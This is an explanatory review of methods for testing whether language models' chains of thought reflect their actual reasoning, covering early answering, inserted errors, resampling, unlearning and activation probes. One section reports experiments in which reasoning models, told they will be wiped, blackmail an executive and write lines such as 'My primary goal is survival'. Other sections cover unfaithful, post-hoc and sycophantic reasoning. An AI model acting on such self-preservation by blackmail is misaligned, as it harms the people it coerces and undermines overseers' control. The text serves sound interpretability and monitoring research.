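With worked examples but no reasoning, the model was right 79.7% of the time, so answering sub-questions in separate contexts kept only about a third of the accuracy gain from chain of thought. But it scored best on all three measures of faithfulness. Answering sub-questions in one context made the model more sensitive to mistakes than chain of thought did, but also more easily swayed by a biased prompt.

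The last row averages two kinds of bias. In one, the correct answer to every worked example was "A", which made little difference to any of the procedures. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by 21.3 points for chain of thought, 29.1 for sub-questions in one context and 9.2 for sub-questions in separate contexts. None of the explanations the researchers read mentioned the suggestion.

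Separate contexts help because the model doesn't see the user's suggestion when it answers a sub-question. If a user says "I think it's summer in Canada", the model does not see that remark while working out which hemisphere Canada is in. But it does see the remark when it chooses the sub-questions, so it could ask whether Canada has hot summers and leave out the hemispheres. Each answer would be correct, but together they would be one-sided. A sub-question can also repeat the suggestion, and the model sees the suggestion again when making the final choice. These influences may account for the remaining drop of 9.2 points.

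### Corrupting steps at different positions

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a finer measure than whether the answer changes. They corrupt one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, delete everything after it, and measure the model's margin. This is the raw score of the correct answer's token minus that of the best alternative. The effect of the corruption is

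$$100\times\frac{\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}-\text{margin}_{\text{corrupt}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The paper also divides both margins by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels. The effect is 75 if the margin falls from 8 to 2, and −50 if it rises from 8 to 12.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average effect was about 96 for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of made-up logic puzzles, it was 21 for Llama, 84 for DeepSeek and −52 for Gemma, although all three got at least 99% of the puzzles right. Gemma's negative score means it became more confident in the correct answer when its reasoning was damaged and cut short.

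Ye and colleagues call the step with the largest effect the "reasoning horizon" and place it 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, but their table shows a range of 63% to 100%. For Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA, the last step had the largest effect, so there were no later steps that could be unimportant.

The deletion also makes the position results hard to interpret. A late step may have little effect because the model ignores it or, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because the earlier steps were already enough. Corrupting an early step also removes most of the chain. Cutting the chain at the same place without adding an error would help separate these effects.

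Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, instead let the model continue after the corrupted step. With Gemma 2 9B, errors a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. Early errors therefore had larger effects, whereas Ye and colleagues found the largest effects late. The designs probably explain much of the difference, since an early error can affect many later steps when the model continues, while a late error comes right before the answer when the model has to answer at once.

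### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are trained to write a long trace before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied early answering to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and report which answer, if any, the trace had reached. Comparing the two results shows whether the trace has already stated the answer the model would give. If the trace states that answer in its first line and then elaborates, the answer is not concealed.

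On MMLU, where most questions need recall, the two models could often give their final answer long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the answers emerged more gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the two kinds of prediction improved as the trace went on, with 0 meaning that they improved together. The difference fell from 0.505 on MMLU to 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, but only from 0.334 to 0.185 for GPT-OSS. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise reports that, across nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, the most common mismatch was text that continued after the model had settled on an answer, though such a trace could still improve accuracy.

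Jia and Mu tested a small reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Inserted errors led it to a wrong answer in 2.7% of MMLU cases, compared with 62.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, they edited the write-up that follows the reasoning trace, and the model may already have worked out the answer by then. The low rate is therefore weak evidence of how much the model relies on the trace itself.

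In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) started the reasoning of twelve open models with a plausible but flawed argument written by OpenAI's o3, then let the models continue. They classified 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful, mostly because the reasoning and the answer supported different positions without explanation. Unfaithful outputs were most common in mathematics and code. Adding reinforcement learning after training on supervised examples could also make outputs less faithful without lowering accuracy.

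### Reliance or difficulty?

A model that can answer a question without written reasoning will give the same answer wherever that reasoning is cut off, so a low early-answering score may show only that the question was easy. The 2023 results fit this objection well, since in the task table above the score falls almost every time accuracy without reasoning rises.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison of model sizes with three other families of models. Larger Llama 2 models also changed their answers less often. But some small models kept the same answer because they preferred a particular letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided the share of unchanged answers by how often a model picks the same letter when the options are reordered. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely, with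 an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction.

But the correction itself produces part of that correlation. A model that always picks "A" keeps the same letter after every shuffle, so it scores 1 divided by 1, or 1. A model that always picks the right option out of four keeps the same letter after only a quarter of random shuffles, so it scores 1 divided by 0.25, or 4. The 0.74 therefore overstates the evidence for the objection, but the objection doesn't depend on it.

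Jia and Mu's results support the objection and suffer less from this problem. Errors led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of GSM8K cases, 22.3% of MMLU cases and 40.9% of cases from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Human annotators found smaller differences in the same order in a random sample (0%, 15% and 24%). Changed numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task, so the low GSM8K figure was not due to the kind of edit. The kind of edit still mattered on that task, where false statements in words misled the model only 18.6% of the time.

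Even a high score on hard questions may not show that the model normally reasons through its text. Jia and Mu tested only questions the model first answered correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. Llama got 40.8% of the MMLU questions right. If it guessed among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, nearly half of its correct answers were guesses. A confident false statement could easily change those answers.

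Defenders can reply that reliance is worth measuring whatever causes it. If the model would have given the same answer without the text, a reader should know that. Lanham and colleagues never presented any one test as proof of faithfulness, and they had no independent record of the model's reasoning to check the tests against. Question difficulty can't explain Radhakrishnan and colleagues' results, because they gave the same model the same questions under all three procedures.

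Another reply is that the hard cases matter most. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. If so, a chain of thought could be useful for monitoring a difficult plan even if it is useless for monitoring easy recall.

Han and colleagues also found little connection between accuracy and their measure after controlling for differences between models and between tasks. This suggests that their measure doesn't only capture accuracy, but controlling for these differences also removes much of the variation in difficulty. On balance, the tests are useful for comparing ways of reasoning on the same questions, but they are a poor basis for calling one model more faithful than another because the same questions are easier for a stronger model.

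### Corrected errors and unfamiliar text

Suppose a researcher changes step 2 to "Canada is in the southern hemisphere", and the model continues, "Wait, Canada is in the northern hemisphere", and answers "winter". The correction shows that the model took the changed step into account, but because the answer hasn't changed, the inserted-mistake test counts this as a sign that the model ignored its reasoning.

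Jia and Mu therefore distinguish open corrections from silent bypasses, in which the model continues as if the error were not there. On GSM8K, 1.6% of Gemma's continuations contained an open correction and 94.5% were silent bypasses, so open correction explains little of the insensitivity on easy maths. On MMLU the rates were 36.3% and 41.5%, but this split is unreliable. Across all the continuations that reached the right answer, the share labelled as bypasses ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the instructions given to the judge model. Human annotators found that the judge counted too many corrections under the main instructions. The annotators agreed with each other on every case when deciding only whether the error had led to a wrong answer.

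Han and colleagues try to give credit for corrections. A model that departs from the inserted argument still counts as consistent if it identifies the flaw, but not if it changes course silently. But to count as faithful, it must also take a different position, in its reasoning or its answer, from the one it took without the insertion. Under the definition as printed, a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original position in both its reasoning and its answer does not count as faithful.

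Editing also gives the model text it would not have written. The model may respond to the oddness of an inserted sentence, and that response may reveal little about how it treats its own reasoning. Han and colleagues had this problem when they tried to test closed models, which often treated the inserted reasoning as something the user had said. Early answering has a milder version of the problem because it interrupts the model where it would normally have continued.

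Jia and Mu reply that models often receive wrong steps they did not write, such as in search results or another AI agent's output. They also found that continuations ending in a wrong answer reused more of the inserted words than silent bypasses did, so the models were probably following the error rather than just failing at random. The tests are therefore informative about how a model handles corrupted text. To study undisturbed reasoning, it may be better to have the model write the alternative steps itself, by resampling from the point of interest.

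## Measuring the effect of single sentences by resampling

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) have the model write alternatives to a sentence in its own chain of thought. They cut the chain just before the sentence and have the model continue from there many times. Because the model picks its words partly at random, some continuations start with a different sentence. If these continuations reach different answers from those that keep the original sentence, the sentence influenced the answer.

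### Counterfactual importance

To score a sentence $S$, Bogdan and colleagues take four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning just before $S$ and generate 100 continuations. Each begins with a replacement sentence, $T$.
2. Cut the reasoning just after $S$ and generate another 100.
3. Discard the continuations from the first set in which $T$ means nearly the same as $S$.
4. Compare the final answers in the rest of the first set with those in the second.

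For the third step, a small model turns each sentence into a vector, and $T$ counts as different if its cosine similarity to $S$ is below 0.8, the median in their data. The score, called counterfactual importance, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers:

$$\text{importance}(S)=\sum_a p'(a)\log_2\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p'(a)$ is the share of the remaining first set that ends in answer $a$, and $p(a)$ is the share of the second set that does. The score is 0 if the shares are the same.

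Suppose $S$ is "Canada is in the northern hemisphere" and the continuations come out like this:

| Continuations | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| With $S$ (100) | 90 | 10 |
| From before $S$, all (100) | 70 | 30 |
| From before $S$, different meaning (40) | 16 | 24 |

The importance is 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 1.08 bits. Without the third step, it would be only 0.22 bits, because 60 of the replacements also put Canada in the north.

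The score doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* therefore uses a step's "advantage", the change in the probability of the model's original answer when the step is added. Without a filter for meaning, the advantage in the example is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20.

### Plans and doubts against calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used ten competition maths problems that DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, giving 20 chains averaging 144 sentences each. GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that state a plan, express doubt or backtrack had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that calculate or recall facts. The pattern was similar in an 8-billion-parameter Llama version of R1.

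Early answering gave a different ranking, in which calculations changed the answers most. This method gives the model no chance to carry out a plan, so a plan is of little use to it.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, but the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model suggested converting the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that reached 19 had been falling for several sentences and rose sharply at this one, but early answering did not reveal the sentence's role.

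The calculations may still have been necessary, since resampling only finds places where the reasoning could have gone another way. Once the model has decided to convert the number, it will probably do the arithmetic whichever sentence comes next. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* makes the same point about evaluating a logical expression. If the model gets it right from every starting point, each step has zero advantage, even though the answer depends logically on the intermediate values.

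Calculation sentences also have fewer replacements that differ in meaning, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such replacements. But this probably doesn't explain why calculations score low, because the divergence can't be negative, so random differences between small samples tend to raise it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* later reported a result that only partly agrees. When Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller reasoning model, answered correctly, its most influential steps were calculations and expressions of doubt. There is therefore stronger evidence that doubt matters than that plans matter more than calculations.

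Influential steps were also rare. With that model's reasoning mode off, about 2% of its steps clearly changed the probability of its answer by more than ten percentage points, and the share was even lower with the mode on. Correct reasoning may often have no single decisive sentence. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), 87% of the reasoning chains in which the model accepted a user's wrong suggestion contained a highly important sentence, compared with 13% of correct chains.

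### Ideas that return after deletion

If the model writes something other than "Canada is in the northern hemisphere", it may still write "Canada lies above the equator" two sentences later. The first sentence will then seem unimportant, although the idea never left the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, measure how persistently an idea returns:

1. Resample from the sentence.
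2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, cut the text there and resample again.
4. Stop when the idea no longer appears.

The idea's resilience is the number of rounds in which it reappears before a continuation omits it. If it reappears in the first two continuations but not the third, its resilience is 2. A stricter version of counterfactual importance uses only continuations in which the idea never appears.

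Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario in which the model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and resampled every sentence 100 times.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance under the stricter measure was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Plans had higher importance, a difference that was largely absent under the original measure.

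Stating the survival motive made little difference to what the models did next. Macar and colleagues are rightly cautious about concluding from this that the models did not blackmail the executive to save themselves. Deleting a sentence about survival doesn't remove the motive, if there is one. Every continuation also still follows a prompt with an instruction to consider what the situation means for the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals.

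The stricter measure selects continuations partly by what the model writes later, which is a weakness because those without the idea may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Sentences the model would have written itself

Macar and colleagues also compared resampling with editing by hand. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives into the reasoning about blackmail. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or from the same model in a different context. For resampling, they had the model continue from the insertion point many times and chose continuations that began with a sentence that had the intended meaning.

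The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, and not in a consistent direction. The model's own sentences had larger effects, and some types eliminated blackmail. The model's immediate reactions differed less. It changed its plan after 64.7% of the handwritten sentences and 67.4% of its own, and ignored 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. Many of the changes that followed handwritten sentences evidently did not last.

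Part of the difference may be that the model's own sentences fit the text better. Its sentence "However, that's speculative" casts doubt on the idea just before it, whereas the handwritten "is this really the right approach?" could appear anywhere in the text. The pattern was different on maths problems, where the model ignored only 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of its own. Its own sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on the text that followed. Handwritten edits therefore seem less misleading in the maths experiments described earlier than they would be in studies of decisions.

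### The true-thinking score

Redundancy among steps is a problem for any test that changes only one. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that experiments on single steps gave negative results, probably because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, therefore test each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in them. They add or subtract 1, 2 or 3 from the numbers in a step, or delete the step if it has none. Then they make the model answer at once and record the probability of its original answer, $y^*$. If $C$ is the earlier text, $s$ the step, and $C'$ and $s'$ their altered versions, the two effects are

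$$N=P(y^*\mid C,s)-P(y^*\mid C,s')$$

$$U=P(y^*\mid C',s)-P(y^*\mid C',s')$$

and the true-thinking score is

$$\text{TTS}=\tfrac12\bigl(|N|+|U|\bigr)$$

$N$ measures whether the step is necessary when everything else is correct, and $U$ measures whether the step can recover the answer when the earlier text is wrong. The table gives invented probabilities for three kinds of step.

| Step | $C,s$ | $C,s'$ | $C',s$ | $C',s'$ | Score |
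|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check that repeats an earlier result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.305 |
| The second of two numbers to be added | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.400 |
| A check that the model ignores | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

With the context intact, the first and third steps look almost equally useless, because the earlier result already determines the answer. Only the altered context shows that the model can use the first step. But the altered context alone would not show the second step's effect, because that step can't produce the right sum when the other number is wrong.

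On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations. On harder problems from the AIME competition, only 2.3% of the steps written by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored above 0.7. Removing the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps preserved most of its accuracy on MATH, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

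Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps "decorative", which seems too strong. Like early answering, the score can miss plans, and it can be low because the question is easy. The first step of a long derivation may also score near 0 because the model can't yet work out the answer with or without it. The shares are better evidence of how much text a model could do without when it answers than of how much text played no part in reaching the answer.

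### Whether readers can see which steps matter

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can identify these influences by reading a model's reasoning. The reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B working on 15 school maths problems. For each of 50 questions, 80 people with university degrees saw a target sentence and four earlier ones. They had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion would make the model write something different in place of the target.

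Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On the 25 questions where at least half agreed, the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is worse than chance, which suggests that they were misreading the text in a consistent way.

In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target sentence multiplies 20 by 4. Most participants chose the earlier sentence that gives the ratio, which was sensible because the calculation uses it. But the model had repeated the ratio just before the target, so deleting the first mention had no effect. The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep".

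In another case, the target was "Wait, is that right?" and the correct choice was "Okay, let's see." Readers could not be expected to guess this, and the influence may be very small. Levy and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable next token. If two continuations are almost equally probable, a trivial deletion can change which one is more probable and so produce a different sentence, whereas repeated sampling would show only a slight change in probabilities. Their test also measures the effect on the next sentence, which may not affect the final answer.

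*Legibility is Not Interpretability* avoids both problems by sampling 50 continuations per step to measure effects on the final answer, although its readers are language models. It compares two similar steps in a geometry solution, each suggesting that the model may have made a mistake. The step about a possible error in the problem setup had no effect, while the step about possibly misplacing point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

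The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements allows. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% when the answer was right. The higher score may partly reflect an easy clue, since the influential step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the answer.

### What this means for reasoning graphs

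People can agree closely on the structure of a text without knowing what influenced the model. In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), annotators drew graphs of 31 reasoning traces and agreed on the arrows with a Krippendorff's α of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then tried to predict the arrows in a larger, automatically annotated set using another method from *Thought Anchors*. This method stops the model from attending to one sentence and measures how its predictions for later sentences change. On competition problems solved by QwQ-32B, the method predicted the arrows no better than linking each step to the ones nearest to it.

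The attention method may partly explain this result. Its scores had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, and blocking a sentence puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. Still, together with the reading tests, the result is a good reason not to assume that arrows drawn from the text show causation.

This matters a great deal when the graph is used to label steps as wasted, and less for PARC or the coherent filter, which use it to check whether claims have the premises they need. The proposal to convert 66666 to decimal was the most important sentence in the solution, but a graph of logical support would leave it off-path because it is not a premise of any later claim. *ReasoningFlow* would connect it, because it has separate arrows from plans to the steps that carry them out.

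### Cost, step boundaries and what influence means

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences needs about 14,400 continuations. Bogdan and colleagues' chains averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that long, analysing one chain means generating roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method more suitable for later analysis than for monitoring a model as it works. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that resampling the rest of the chain gives a less local measure than scoring the effect on a particular later sentence.

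The results also depend on where the researchers divide the text. Bogdan and colleagues score sentences, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* splits the text at blank lines, so one of its steps can contain several sentences. If an idea takes two sentences, replacing only one of them may have little effect, because the other still conveys it. This makes a figure such as "2% of steps" hard to compare between papers.

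A sentence can have a large, well-measured effect without being a true report of the model's computation. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for a technology job. For one résumé, the sentence "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points, though nothing in the sentence suggests that being bilingual counts against him. Resampling also doesn't directly show computation the model didn't write down, such as the effect of a hint it never mentions. It doesn't remove what the model already knows either, so other researchers delete the information in a step from the model's weights.

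## Intervening on the model's weights and activations

If a researcher deletes "Canada is in the northern hemisphere" from a chain of thought, the model can still answer "winter" because its weights encode that fact, so the step will seem unimportant. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) therefore changes the model instead of the text. The researchers train the model to forget one step, then ask the question again without letting it write a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the original answer probably depended on the knowledge in that step.

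This measures what they call "parametric faithfulness", named after the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Tests that edit the text measure "contextual faithfulness".

### Forgetting one step

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question directly, then writes a chain of thought and answers again. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers match.
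2. A program splits the chain into sentences.
3. For each sentence, the researchers take a copy of the original model and train it for five rounds to make that sentence less probable.
4. They ask the changed copy for a direct answer.

The training method is negative preference optimisation, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024. Let $p_0(s)$ and $p_\theta(s)$ be the probabilities that the original and the changed model give to step $s$. In its standard form, the method minimises

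$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(s)}{p_0(s)}\right)^{\beta}\right)+D(p_\theta,p_0)$$

The first term shrinks as the step becomes less probable. The second measures how far the changed model's predictions have moved from the original's on four steps from other questions, which discourages changes to unrelated behaviour. Tutek and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. At that value, the push to lower the step's log-probability falls to about 18% of its initial strength once the step is ten billion times less probable. A method that simply trained against the step would keep pushing at full strength, which could wreck the model.

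They also train only one weight matrix in each layer, of a kind that earlier research linked to factual memory, and they train only on nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. Training on every word often left the models unable to write out any reasoning.

Three checks suggest that the forgetting was fairly precise. The step's probability fell by an average of 19% to 72%, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, 95% to 99% of answers stayed the same. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 points.

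### How often the answer changed

Tutek and colleagues tested four models on about 230 questions from each of four datasets. Two contain school science questions. In the Sports set, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that require several facts, such as whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each cell below shows the percentage of chains in which forgetting at least one step changed the answer, followed by the percentage of individual steps that changed the answer when forgotten.

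| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 40 / 20 | 44 / 19 | 29 / 13 | 31 / 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64 / 24 | 69 / 30 | 65 / 26 | 71 / 27 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 / 23 | 60 / 32 | 45 / 21 | 48 / 22 |
| Phi-3 mini | 39 / 16 | 46 / 21 | 54 / 25 | 22 / 8 |

The rates for single steps are well above the 1% to 5% of unrelated answers that changed, so general damage to the model can't explain most of the changes in its answers. A stricter control would make the model forget a sentence it hadn't written on the same topic.

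The influential steps are concentrated in a minority of chains. Chains on ARC-Challenge had about eight steps, and with Llama 3 8B, 20% of steps changed the answer. If those steps had been scattered at random, more than 80% of chains would have contained at least one, but only 40% did. In those chains, roughly half of all steps changed the answer. This may be because several sentences in a chain repeat the same knowledge, or because some answers are so unsettled that forgetting almost anything related will change them. In the second case, we learn little about the particular step from the result.

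The rates also depend on how strongly the researchers train the model to forget a step. In a trial with 30 ARC-Challenge questions, the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 7% at the gentlest setting to 70% at the strongest, which also changed 19% of unrelated answers. For the main experiment, Tutek and colleagues chose the setting that reduced the step's probability most while changing no more than about 5% of unrelated answers. They found a correlation of about 0.93 between the strength of the forgetting and the rate of changed answers, which they took as a sign that the chains are generally faithful. But growing damage to the model would produce the same correlation. The table is therefore weak evidence that the 3-billion-parameter Llama's explanations are more faithful than the larger model's.

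The rates Tutek and colleagues report can be too low or too high, so they are not strictly a lower bound on faithfulness, as the paper describes them. They can be too low because an answer may stay the same if the forgetting was incomplete or the model had another way to reach it. For example, a model that forgets where Canada is may still associate Australian summers with Canadian winters. The rates can be too high when a step just states the answer. In one of the paper's examples, forgetting such a step lowered the answer's probability. But a model that has learned not to write "so it is winter in Canada" will probably be less likely to answer "winter", whatever its original reasons for that answer. One such step is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful.

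They also had the changed models write new chains of thought. GPT-4o mini judged that 67% to 94% of these supported a different answer from the original chain. The sample included only cases in which the answer after reasoning had also changed, so the result mainly shows that the new reasoning usually matched the new answer, rather than that the change was deep.

### Steps that people consider important

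Tutek and colleagues rank the steps in a chain by how far forgetting each one lowers the probability of the original answer. They also asked 15 volunteers, all graduate students familiar with language technology, to rate how strongly 100 steps supported the model's answers. The correlation between these ratings and the drops in probability was only 0.15. It was 0.27 when they left out steps where forgetting had made the original answer more probable.

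Each step received only one rating, so noise probably accounts for some of the mismatch. The volunteers were also rating what each step contributes to the argument rather than what it contributed to the model's answer. As in Levy and colleagues' reading test, people could judge the argument without knowing how the model reached its answer. For example, "Canada is in the northern hemisphere" deserves a high rating because it strongly supports "winter", even if the model answered by associating Canada with snow.

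### Removing features shared by two answers

Unlearning takes about 25 minutes per question for an 8-billion-parameter model, but changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, takes only seconds. Wang, Wang and colleagues published a test that changes activations in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (September 2026).

Their test uses sparse autoencoders, which are tools that split activations into features. At each layer of Gemma 2 2B, the activation for one token is a list of 2,304 numbers, few of which mean anything by themselves. The autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of features from a dictionary of about 16,000, of which only 60 to 75 are typically active at once. Many features match something recognisable, such as Chinese names in Roman letters. The test then works as follows:

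1. The model answers directly. The autoencoder lists the features active at the point where the model is about to answer.
2. The model writes a chain of thought, reads it along with the question, and answers again. The autoencoder lists the active features at the same point.
3. The researchers subtract the features on both lists from the activation behind the direct answer.
4. They measure how far the probability of that answer drops.

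If $r$ is the activation, $S$ the set of shared features, $a_i$ the strength of feature $i$ and $d_i$ what it adds to the activation at unit strength, then

$$r'=r-\sum_{i\in S}a_i d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta p=P(\hat y\mid r)-P(\hat y\mid r')$$

where $\hat y$ is the model's answer. A large drop means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after reasoning. Wang and colleagues interpret a drop near zero as a possible sign of post-hoc rationalisation.

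The table gives the average drop over all layers. The second number in each cell comes from a control that removed random features active only in the direct answer.

| Model | LogiQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.37 / 0.20 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.19 | 0.16 / 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.64 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.18 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
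| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 / 0.03 | 0.28 / 0.06 | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.07 | 0.81 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues describe the control values as close to zero, which is fair for the Gemma models but not for Llama, where they are about half as large as the main effect. Results were broadly similar for two similar controls, one that drew random features from either answer and one that matched the overall size of the change to the activation. Removing extra features from the direct answer, on top of the shared ones, changed the drop by at most 0.12.

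The controls could not always remove as many features as the main test. On LogiQA, Llama had an average of 13 shared features but only 4 that were active in the direct answer alone. The comparison is fairer for the two Qwen models on OpenBookQA and ARC-Easy, where the two groups were about equal in size. The shared features still had three to five times the effect of the other group, which is good evidence that they matter more than other active features. But removing an equal number of the strongest features had about the same effect as removing the shared ones, so the shared features may have a larger effect partly because strong features tend to be active both times.

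Scores from different datasets are hard to compare, because the drop in an answer's probability can't exceed its initial probability. Every model had its smallest drops on GSM8K, where removing the strongest features lowered the probability by only 0.04 to 0.19, probably because the initial probability was low. Scores also depend on the layer. For Llama on LogiQA, the average over layers is 0.15, but the best layer reaches 0.35. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the average or the peak, which leaves researchers a lot of freedom in choosing a score.

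### High overlap, weak connection

Wang and colleagues' central result is about overlap, the similarity between the two lists of features when weighted by strength. Measuring overlap takes less compute than removing features, and it could replace removal if high overlap meant that the shared features were driving the answer. To test this, they split the questions at the median, once by overlap and once by the drop in probability. Of the questions with high overlap, 54% also had a large drop, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between overlap and drop ranged from 0.01 to 0.22. A model's activations can therefore be similar with and without reasoning even if the shared features have little effect on the answer.

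The drop in the answer's probability may not show that the reasons were shared. When the researchers compare the activations, the model is about to give the same answer both times. Suppose it reaches "winter" by association when it answers directly and by working through the hemispheres when it reasons. Both activations may contain a feature for winter. Removing that feature would make the answer less probable, and this would count as evidence for the explanation.

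Wang and colleagues ran two checks of this. In the first, they exempted from removal the features that respond to an answer letter by itself, and 99.7% of the effect remained. But the features that respond to reading a "B" may not be the ones that matter when a model chooses option B. In the second, they exempted features that were shared on more than 90% of questions. The effect was unchanged for the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained for Llama on LogiQA, so most of the effect there came from features that have little to do with any particular question.

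The test does give low scores to some bad explanations. When Gemma 2 2B had to choose a characteristic that people are not born with, it wrote that skills come from experience and height from genetics, then answered "height". The drop was 0.16. However, the model's average on that dataset was only 0.28, and a reader could see the fault without looking at any activations.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

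Two studies from March 2026 examine a model's activations before it has written any reasoning. Both use probes, which are classifiers trained to predict something from activations.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, worked with five models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the activation at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and let the model finish. Their probe is the average activation before a "yes" minus the average before a "no":

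$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new activation aligns with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". The table gives the range over the five models. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | −10 to +12 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | −1 to +3 |
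| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81–0.96 | +7 to +11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0 to +24 |

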